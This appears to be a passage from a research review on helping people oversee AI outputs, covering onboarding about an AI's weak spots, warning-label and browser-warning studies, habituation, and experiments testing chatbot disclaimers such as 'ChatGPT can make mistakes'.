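A description of weak spots can improve discrimination even if it doesn't make people better at judging an individual output. In the earlier example, a reviewer sees 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among 25 outputs of a recognisable type, such as scans from an old machine.

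A reviewer who knows that errors are more common in scans from the old machine can be more suspicious of those scans and less suspicious of the rest. If c falls from 0.64 to −0.32 for the 25 old-machine scans and rises to 1.2 for the other 75, the reviewer catches about 14 errors instead of 10 and rejects about 6 good outputs instead of 8. Total mistakes fall from 18 to 12. Across all 100 outputs, d′ rises from 1.28 to about 1.95, although it is still 1.28 within each group.

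A general warning gives the reviewer no reason to treat the old machine's scans differently, so it is likely to move the criterion by a similar amount for both types of scan. Cabrera and colleagues did not analyse their results using signal detection, but they observed more correction in the weak spots and more reliance elsewhere, the two changes that produce the gain in this example.

### Learning rules from what people already do

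A list of an AI's weak spots can still mislead people if they are even worse than the AI at those cases. The Paderborn participants, for example, would usually have done better following the AI than their own judgement. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that takes people's own performance into account.

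The researchers first collect data on how well people do a task alone, and on when they choose to use the AI's answer without any onboarding. A computer program then maps the examples so that similar ones lie close together, and searches the map for regions where people would do better by changing their habits. It scores each region by

gain = Σ (loss from people's existing choices − loss from following the rule)

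where the sum runs over the examples in the region. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain is the number of extra right answers that the rule would produce. A region in which people already use the AI sensibly has no gain, so the program does not produce a rule for it. It also requires each region to be neither too small nor too large, and the best choice, to use the AI or ignore it, to be the same for most of its examples.

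A language model then describes each region in words. The program looks for examples outside the region that fit the description and examples inside it that don't, and the language model revises the description to account for them. New users learn the resulting rules during onboarding. Having the model write the descriptions addresses a weakness that the researchers had found in earlier work, where participants had to describe the regions themselves and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better than the others.

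Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. When people worked with the AI to spot traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car, onboarding raised their accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. When people answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, onboarding had no effect. Displaying the rules' recommendations during that task, without onboarding, made people less accurate.

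The traffic-light rules may have been easier to apply because people can see at a glance whether a picture is dark or blurred. An AI's errors on exam questions may not follow any pattern that a short rule can describe. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the method would work only for systems whose errors follow patterns that users can recognise.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people deal with false answers from AI and reaches a similar judgement. It finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that information about where AI tends to fail looks more promising but has limited evidence. The promising results come mainly from Cabrera and colleagues and from a study that matched a language model's explanations to its actual confidence. Better evidence would come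 from an experiment that gave one group a general warning and another specific descriptions of the same AI's failures.

### An exercise that made people reject good advice

Showing people an AI's mistakes can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before a training exercise and ten after, and the AI was right about eight in each set.

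In the exercise, participants went through eight more reviews, corrected highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI was right. They then learned whether it was right and which highlights they should have changed. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the AI. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Groups that did the exercise | Before | After |
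|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 64% | 61% |

Before the exercise, when the AI contradicted them, participants rejected 64% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones, so they could hardly tell which were which. Afterwards, they rejected 61% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones, so the exercise had not helped them tell the two apart.

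The exercise made the AI look much worse than it was, because the AI was wrong on four of the eight training reviews but on only two of every ten in the test. Participants had already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews, and their guess for the second ten was much the same. Reliance fell most among those who saw the AI's mistakes first. When only the AI was right, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer fell from 43% to 29%. People may need to see many errors to learn what they look like, but the trainer should then also tell them how rare the errors are.

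Fatigue may explain some of the decline in the second set of reviews, since participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study that the researchers expected to take 30. Changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the exercise groups and the control group. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the exercise failed to help than that it did harm.

The Berlin students gained more from seeing failures because they could check whether the aid was right by opening the relevant readings. Participants who doubted the AI's answer about a hotel review had only the text, the highlights and some guidelines to judge it by.

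People can respond to an AI's errors by using it less overall, even when they see the errors as they work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people made diagrams with a generative AI tool. The researchers, some of them at Microsoft, planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the tool less, which is reasonable if the tool is worse. But we can't tell from how often people use a tool whether they have learned which of its outputs to doubt. The researchers suggest varying how easily users can learn the pattern of errors in future experiments.

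### When the list is out of date

Any description of where an AI fails applies to one version of it. Developers usually try to fix the weak spots they find, and Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners said that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways. An update can therefore remove errors that users have learned to expect and introduce new ones.

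An outdated description of where an AI fails can be worse than none, because people who know where it fails tend to check less elsewhere. Suppose an update fixes the problem with scans from the old machine but introduces as many errors elsewhere, so that a fifth of the outputs of every type are wrong. A reviewer who still follows the old description now misses 11 to 12 of the 20 errors and rejects 9 to 10 good outputs, for a total of about 21 mistakes, compared with 18 for a reviewer who never saw the description.

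Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers rerun their tests after each update and give users new descriptions with the new model. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it, because no participant's AI changed. Users would also have to unlearn the old description. The Berlin students still trusted the aid less an hour and a half after a single failure, although it had worked correctly since, so users may keep habits they learned from an old version after it is replaced.

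Mozannar and colleagues' method generates onboarding material automatically, so it could make new descriptions easier to produce. But it needs data on when people choose to rely on the AI, and an update may change those choices too. It also needs test examples that the new model has not seen in training, because otherwise the model will appear more accurate than it is. An organisation that receives updates from an outside supplier would have to gather some of this evidence again after each update, or describe only weaknesses it has confirmed in the current version.

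## What warning labels on products, web browsers and news show

Researchers began testing short warnings decades before chatbots existed, first on products such as chemicals and medicines, and later in web browsers and on news headlines. The warnings that changed behaviour most tended to concern one particular item and offer an easy way to avoid the danger. A sentence like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" stays true of every version but gives readers much less to act on than a list of the AI's weak spots, which can go out of date with the next update.

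### From noticing a label to acting on it

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets out the communication–human information processing model of how people process warnings. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a warning through a channel, such as a printed label. The reader must then pay attention to it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and act. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a later version that divides attention into noticing the warning and continuing to attend to it. This version also accounts for the reader's surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people.

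A warning can fail at any of these steps. If one in five of the remaining readers dropped out at each of the six steps, about a quarter of all readers would act on the warning. The table applies the model to a disclaimer that ChatGPT users see: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

| Step | What the reader has to do | Why the disclaimer may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Look at the line | It is small and in the same place on every visit |
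| Attend | Read to the end | The answer the reader asked for is on the same screen |
| Understand | Work out what could be wrong | "Mistakes" could mean a clumsy phrase or a dangerous dose |
| Believe | Accept that it applies to this answer | The last 50 answers seemed fine |
| Be motivated | Decide that checking is worth the effort | It mentions no consequences, and checking may take longer than asking did |
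| Act | Check the answer against something reliable | The reader may not know where to look |

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and instructions for avoiding it. They prefer explicit wording, such as "Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured", because people who read explicit warnings understand the hazard better and intend to be more careful. The ChatGPT disclaimer has no signal word, doesn't state the consequences, and describes the hazard and how to avoid it only vaguely.

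A fuller warning on a tool that summarises patient records might read: "Caution: summaries sometimes leave out drug allergies, which can lead to a harmful prescription. Open the allergy list before prescribing." To write this, someone would first have to find out that the tool leaves out allergies. A general-purpose chatbot has too many possible failures to cover in two sentences.

Even a clear warning may have no effect if complying is inconvenient. Wogalter and others (1989) found that a sign saying a door was broken and could injure people had almost no effect unless another door was a few feet away. AI users may similarly ignore a warning to verify claims if checking one claim means searching several documents.

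### How much product labels change

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles. It separated labels that urge people to stop or cut down on using a product, such as those on cigarettes, from labels that explain how to use a product safely. The figures below are correlations between the presence of a label and each outcome, where zero means no relationship.

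| Outcome | Stop or cut down | Use safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

If half of all people behaved safely, a correlation of .18 would mean that about 59% did so with a label and 41% without. A correlation of .39 would mean about 70% with a label and 30% without.

For labels that urge people to stop, the effect mostly shrinks towards the end of the chain, as expected if some readers drop out at each step. Safe-use labels, however, affect behaviour more than judgement. People may follow a simple instruction without changing their minds about the product, although the two figures may also differ because they draw on different studies. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since "open the source before you approve this" is a safe-use instruction, but checking a legal argument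 is harder than putting on gloves.

Labels also worked better when other communications had already introduced their message (a correlation of .49). An organisation might therefore make a disclaimer more effective by first explaining, during onboarding, which errors it refers to and how to check for them.

### What fear adds

Of the usual signal words, people associate "danger" with the greatest hazard and "notice" with the least. A *fear appeal* goes further by describing a serious threat and recommending a way to avoid it. Framing AI as dangerous is close to a fear appeal, although it may leave out the recommendation.

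That omission matters according to the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory. The theory distinguishes the severity of a threat from *efficacy*, people's belief that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises it, the theory predicts that people who perceive a serious threat will try to control the danger if their efficacy is high, for instance by getting vaccinated. If their efficacy is low, it predicts that they will try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

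Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the messages also conveyed high efficacy. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013), a stricter analysis, included only the six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy only when threat was high (0.71). This supports the theory, but six studies are too few to establish a general rule.

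A much larger meta-analysis was more favourable to fear appeals. According to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracin and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. They found fear appeals effective in nearly all circumstances and found none in which they backfired. The paper itself, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), also reports that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Supervising an AI is a repeated action, so the average result probably overstates how much fear would help.

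Many fear-appeal studies also measure only what people feel or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that the fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 driving experiments. Threatening messages strongly increased reported fear (r = .64) but did not significantly change how people drove.

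Computer users respond similarly on questionnaires. *When information security depends on font size* reports that a prominent, high-threat security warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than an inconspicuous, low-threat one. The effects were small, and because the warnings differed in both prominence and threat, the comparison cannot show which mattered.

If the efficacy theory is right, a message that an AI may deceive its users, with no advice on how to detect the deception, could lead people to dismiss the message or give up on checking. Adding a step they can carry out, such as running the AI's code in an isolated environment, should make closer supervision more likely. These predictions come from experiments on vaccination, smoking and driving, where people usually know exactly what to do.

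### Clicking through security warnings

Browser makers can observe how people respond to real warnings on their own computers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect a computer, phishing warnings for sites that try to trick people into revealing information, and SSL warnings when a browser cannot confirm that a connection is secure. The table gives the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

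| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These figures contradict the common belief that users ignore every security warning. People heeded most malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always correct. An SSL warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the website's owner has just set up the server badly. In earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings, so some people who clicked through SSL warnings were making a sensible choice.

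Chrome recorded more dismissals of SSL warnings than Firefox partly because it repeated the warning at every visit, whereas Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in an earlier experiment, the design of the warnings accounted for a third to a half of the gap.

People who dismissed Chrome's SSL warnings gave them little thought. Nearly half did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the site took 3.5 seconds. People also dismissed the most common type of SSL error more often and faster than the rarer types. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, though they mention that people may click through expired-certificate warnings less often because they are surprised to see one on a site that used to work.

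All these warnings filled the page and required a decision. People are much more likely to miss a passive indicator, one that doesn't interrupt them, such as a disclaimer beneath a chat window. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Egelman and colleagues in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. None of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw its passive one.

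### A redesign that worked without being understood

Felt and colleagues tried to write a better SSL warning for Chrome. They removed technical terms, shortened the text and gave examples of what an attacker could steal. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced".

To test understanding, researchers asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The second answer was correct. With the new text, 49% chose it, compared with 38% for the old text, but people guessing at random would have done as well.

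The researchers then tested the text and the design separately on people using pre-release versions of Chrome. With the old warning, users stayed away from the site 30.9% of the time. This rose to 32.1% with the new text in the old design and to 58.3% with the new text in the new design. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the rate among users who shared their data rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

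A quarter of all decisions changed, but users' understanding explains little of that change. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so they don't know whether people became better at telling attacks from false alarms. The simplest explanation is that the design made people readier to leave the site whether or not there was an attack, which is a reasonable trade when leaving causes little inconvenience.

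Requiring extra clicks doesn't reliably stop people from dismissing a warning. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. About 85% of users who reached the last confirmation box in Firefox's SSL warning went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click whatever is necessary.

### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

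People respond less to a warning each time they see it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied how people's responses to repeated warnings changed over five days. They scanned 15 people's brains once a day while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the others changed colour, gained a symbol, jiggled or zoomed in.

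Brain responses and eye movements declined within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so they also declined from day to day. The changing warnings held people's attention better, but the response to them did not recover any more overnight. Few people see 160 warnings in half an hour, so the experiment is better evidence of how habituation works than of how quickly it happens in everyday life.

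The researchers' second experiment was closer to everyday life. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to choose, install and rank three apps each weekday from an online store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had to reject any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps.

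The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

At the end of the study, Vance and colleagues asked the students how much the forbidden permissions concerned them, and the average answer was 6 out of 7. Many were still concerned but had stopped acting on that concern. Some may have stopped reading the warnings. Others may have learned that installing a forbidden app did no visible harm, or grown tired of looking for another one. The main measure covered only forbidden apps, so it cannot show whether the changing warnings helped students notice the forbidden permissions or made them reject more apps of every kind.

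Changing a warning's content can also help. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from a rotating set of labels than from a single label. They also note that a familiar warning can remind people of a danger they already know about, even if they barely look at it. A familiar disclaimer may therefore help users who have already learned what to check.

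### General warnings and labels on particular headlines

News readers face a problem similar to an AI supervisor's, because true and false headlines can look equally convincing. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of warning. Some participants read a general warning about misleading articles on social media before rating headlines. Others saw either "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on particular false headlines.

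A general warning and tags on individual headlines both reduced belief in false headlines. Without tags, 29% of participants rated the false headlines as accurate, compared with 19% when the headlines had a "Disputed" tag and 16% when they had a "Rated false" tag. But the general warning also reduced belief in true headlines, which the tags did not.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found the same side effect in a broader set of measures. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in true information as well as false information.

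The effect of a general warning on accuracy depends on how common falsehoods are. If 5 of every 100 headlines are false, and a warning makes people 4 percentage points less likely to believe each headline, true or false, it prevents 0.2 false beliefs and causes 3.8 mistaken doubts. When false headlines are this rare, a general warning would have to lower belief in them much more than belief in true ones to reduce total mistakes.

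Labels on particular items avoid this problem because they give information about the item. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), a review by Martel and Rand, concludes that these labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread. The same researchers later combined 21 experiments with 14,133 people in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024). Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

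### When no label looks like approval

People may assume that an item without a warning label has been checked and found true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, participants who saw labels on some false headlines rated the unlabeled headlines as more accurate than participants who saw no labels did.

Their second experiment, with 1,568 people, measured which headlines participants would consider sharing.

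| Tags that participants saw | Would share tagged false headlines | Would share untagged false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" on some and "True" on others | 13.7% | 26.9% |

With only "False" tags, people became less willing to share tagged headlines but more willing to share untagged false ones. On these figures, tags would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered at least about a third of them. This threshold is rough, because people would have less reason to trust untagged headlines if they knew that tags were rare. When "True" tags were added, people were no longer more willing to share untagged false headlines, since they could see that nobody had checked them.

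Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing tag. If half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers tag half of the false ones, an untagged headline has a two-thirds chance of being true, up from one half. But readers may trust untagged headlines too much if they overestimate how many headlines the fact-checkers have checked.

Clayton and colleagues found no such effect on untagged headlines. Their experiment divided about 3,000 people among more groups, so it could have missed a small effect. The effect is probably real but modest, and it likely varies with how many items have tags and what readers believe about the tagging.

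The same inference may help explain why readers in the British breast-screening study overlooked so many of the cancers the AI left unmarked. They may have taken a missing mark as a sign that the tissue was healthy.

### Applying these results to AI

A pesticide poses the same hazard every time, so its label can name both the injury and the mask that prevents it. An AI's answers vary, so a fixed disclaimer cannot identify which ones are wrong. Like a general warning about misinformation, it would probably lead people who took it seriously to doubt good answers as well as bad ones. Research on product warnings therefore applies best to narrow AI tools whose failures are known and stable.

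AI answers are also mostly right. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a disclaimer on every answer is unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and users will learn that ignoring it rarely causes trouble. People still heed malware warnings partly because those warnings are rare and nearly always correct.

An AI system could instead flag only its doubtful answers. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 5 out of 100 answers were wrong, it would flag about 9 answers. A user who checked only those 9 would catch 4 of the 5 errors with about a tenth of the work of checking all 100. But the fifth error would be among the 91 answers without a flag, where the user is least likely to look. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the error could do.

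Someone who leaves a malware site loses only one page and can usually find another, but someone using an AI may need the answer they asked for, and no button replaces it with a correct one. The Chrome redesign worked by making the safe choice easy. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make checking easy, for example with a button that opens the exact passage an answer relies on. Approval prompts for AI agents do offer a safe choice, because a person can refuse the proposed action, but refusing also stops work the person wanted done.

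Habituation is likely to be worse for AI disclaimers than for the app warnings, because regular users see them far more often than five times a day. Each app warning also listed a different set of permissions, so reading it helped a student decide whether to install that app. A chatbot disclaimer has the same words every time, so users learn nothing about the answer above it by rereading it. Changing the disclaimer's appearance might slow habituation, but only tests of chatbot notices can show whether users would then find more errors.

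## Disclaimers and hallucination warnings in chatbots

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested whether ChatGPT's standing warning changes how medical students respond to a diagnosis that contradicts their own.

In the trial, 186 fourth-year students read three short case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. After each choice, they received feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. They could then keep or change their answer. One randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other did not.

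Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 would mean no effect), with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval implies a rate between about 8% and 32% with it, so the notice could have halved or doubled the rate of switching. Comparing the raw percentages and treating every decision as independent gives a narrower range, about 6 points either way, but even then the notice could have cut switching by a third. The result is therefore too uncertain to support the word "fail" in the paper's title.

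### Why the notice may have made no difference

Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that a warning could hardly lower it further. They point to the average weight students gave its advice, 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). The average in earlier research on advice was 0.30.

This "floor" explanation is plausible but not well supported. When there are only two diagnoses, a student either switches or doesn't, so the 0.15 is equivalent to the share of switches. Much of the earlier research instead used numerical estimates, which people can move partway towards an adviser's figure. The warning also had some room to reduce switching, since 15% is above zero.

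The cases could also explain this result. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who had already chosen one diagnosis had little reason to abandon it, whoever recommended the other. Giving some students the same feedback from a named professor would have shown whether ChatGPT's reputation was the cause.

The students may also have learned nothing new from the notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants already knew that language models hallucinate, and 68% said they had experienced it.

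One result hinted at an effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not warned (p = .059). The warning may have led some of them to think the disagreement through without changing their decision, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The cases were ambiguous by design, so a student's choice to switch or refuse could not be scored as right or wrong. The trial measures how willing people are to take advice. To find out whether a notice helps them catch errors, researchers need questions with right answers.

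### Spotting made-up answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had 419 people rate the accuracy of chatbot answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote three answers to each question: a true one, a "minor" hallucination with a subtle fabrication, and a "major" hallucination with an obvious one. In one example, the minor hallucination changed the true answer, "white", to a pale violet, and the major one changed it to neon green.

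Each participant saw 18 questions with one answer each, six answers of each kind. About half of the participants saw, with every answer, a warning modelled on ChatGPT's September 2023 notice that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating of true answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
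| Average rating of major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor hallucinations rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of true answers unchanged. General suspicion would have lowered both, so the warning seems to have made people better at telling true answers from false ones. But the effect was small. On these figures, a warned participant recognised about one more of the 12 false answers than an unwarned one, and still missed two-thirds of the subtle ones. Warned participants were also no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

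Several features of the experiment probably made the warning more effective. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so a warning about inaccuracy was apt. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, whereas someone using a chatbot at work is usually trying to finish a task and may never ask whether an answer is true. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would tune the warning out as they do with other repeated warnings.

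Chatbots have also changed a lot since GPT-3.5. If their remaining errors are more like the minor hallucinations than the major ones, users will find them harder to catch, with or without a warning.

### One disclaimer and two tasks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate aids. They recruited 400 people for two tasks: answering difficult logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT (the American law-school entrance test) and estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, which was wrong half the time on the LSAT questions.

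One group saw the advice alone. A second also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it because the chatbot might not have their full context. A third saw the advice with the words the model was least certain about highlighted in red. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

Bo and colleagues report how often people followed good and bad advice that differed from their first answer. Those rates can be converted into the measures of discrimination (d′) and readiness to reject (c, where lower means readier). In the table, advice about the jars counts as accepted if a person moved their answer more than halfway towards the AI's number.

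| Task and version of the advice | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| LSAT, highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| LSAT, answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Jars, plain | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 47% | 26% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
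| Jars, answer left out | 55% | 55% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer rejected bad advice more often and good advice slightly less often, so they got better at telling the two apart. With the jars, they rejected both more often, so the disclaimer made them more suspicious but hardly changed their discrimination (d′).

One possible reason is that people can check advice on an LSAT question using the question itself, but they can't check a bean count when some beans are hidden behind others. The general caution in Vicente and Matute's simulated clinic also reduced errors on a task where people could see the mistake. But participants who saw the disclaimer spent hardly any more time on the advice than those who saw the advice without it, which would be surprising if the disclaimer prompted them to check.

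The LSAT result may also be due to chance. It rests on only two questions, and the number of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers report p = .04 for the improvement in the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. Their p-values appear to be one-sided, since comparisons between identical rates have p-values of .4 and .5. A two-sided test, which also allows for a change in the unexpected direction, would give about .08. They also tested three aids on several measures, which makes it more likely that one would look effective by chance.

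Because so much of the advice was bad, even the added suspicion about the jars did some good. Suppose only 10 out of 100 pieces of advice that contradict a user were bad. At the rates for the jars, the disclaimer would lead people to reject about one more bad piece of advice and about five more good ones.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the other two aids rejected more bad advice than those who saw the disclaimer, but they also rejected more good advice. When the final answer to the jar problems was left out, people no longer showed any sign of telling good advice from bad, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the calculation. Highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice without clearly helping them to use it. The one-sentence disclaimer therefore did at least as well as two more sophisticated designs. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional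 users, who haven't yet learned to ignore them, and they cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer made students rely less on a language model's incorrect guidance.

### Less trust in AI but the same belief in its claims

Later experiments have not found the benefit that these two did, although they measured different things. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on people reading a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, which argued that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The 603 participants in the first experiment then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

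People who read the misleading article agreed with the theory more than people who read an unrelated one. Adding the notice after the article had no detectable effect on agreement. The data were about six times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had one. The evidence on trust in AI was inconclusive.

In a third version, the article followed a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. The explanation lowered people's trust in AI, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had read no warning.

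The second experiment, with 620 people, used a longer explanation, which added that AI can invent experts and statistics and that malicious people can use it to mislead others. It didn't suggest that the AI itself had bad motives. Trust fell again. Agreement with the theory fell by 0.25 standard deviations, but this change was not statistically significant. Pooling the two experiments gives a reduction in agreement of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.36. The explanations may have had a small effect that neither experiment was large enough to detect.

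Some participants in the second experiment read a correction after the article. They were told that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and were given a summary of the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement with the theory. People who received both the explanation and the correction agreed with it hardly more than people who had never read the arguments.

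Spearing and colleagues suggest that the explanation alone did little because readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied the missing knowledge, but someone had to check the article first. Their measure also doesn't closely match supervision, because the article dealt with a contested policy on which many readers already had views, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes.

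Lower trust might not be an improvement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to search for information, found that those who trusted chatbots more gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong and more correct answers when it was right. The Paderborn experiments found similar correlations.

### Whether disclaimers make people more confident

A disclaimer could backfire if users took it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims that this happens. In this exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or as a banner at the top.

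Participants rated their trust at an average of 3.94 out of 5. The disclaimer's placement did not significantly affect how much they said it had influenced them. The idea that disclaimers raise trust comes from written comments, including one from a participant who thought the AI seemed aware of its limits and became more confident in it.

That comment shows that a disclaimer can have this effect on someone, but the numbers do not show that the effect is common. The study compares trust between topics, not between texts about AI with and without a disclaimer, and texts about AI received the lowest average trust of the three topics. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because participants who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 for the banner. The disclaimer on the texts about AI called them general information about AI systems, so some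 participants may not have realised they were supposed to be judging an AI's answers.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found no consistent effect from disclaimers. They showed 115 people 15 conversations with a medical chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. Depending on the conversation, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and up to 88% said so when there wasn't. Participants seemed to respond more to the advice itself. In one conversation, the chatbot told a person with recurring heartburn to ignore it and added that its advice was no substitute for a medical opinion. Most participants rejected the advice as inaccurate.

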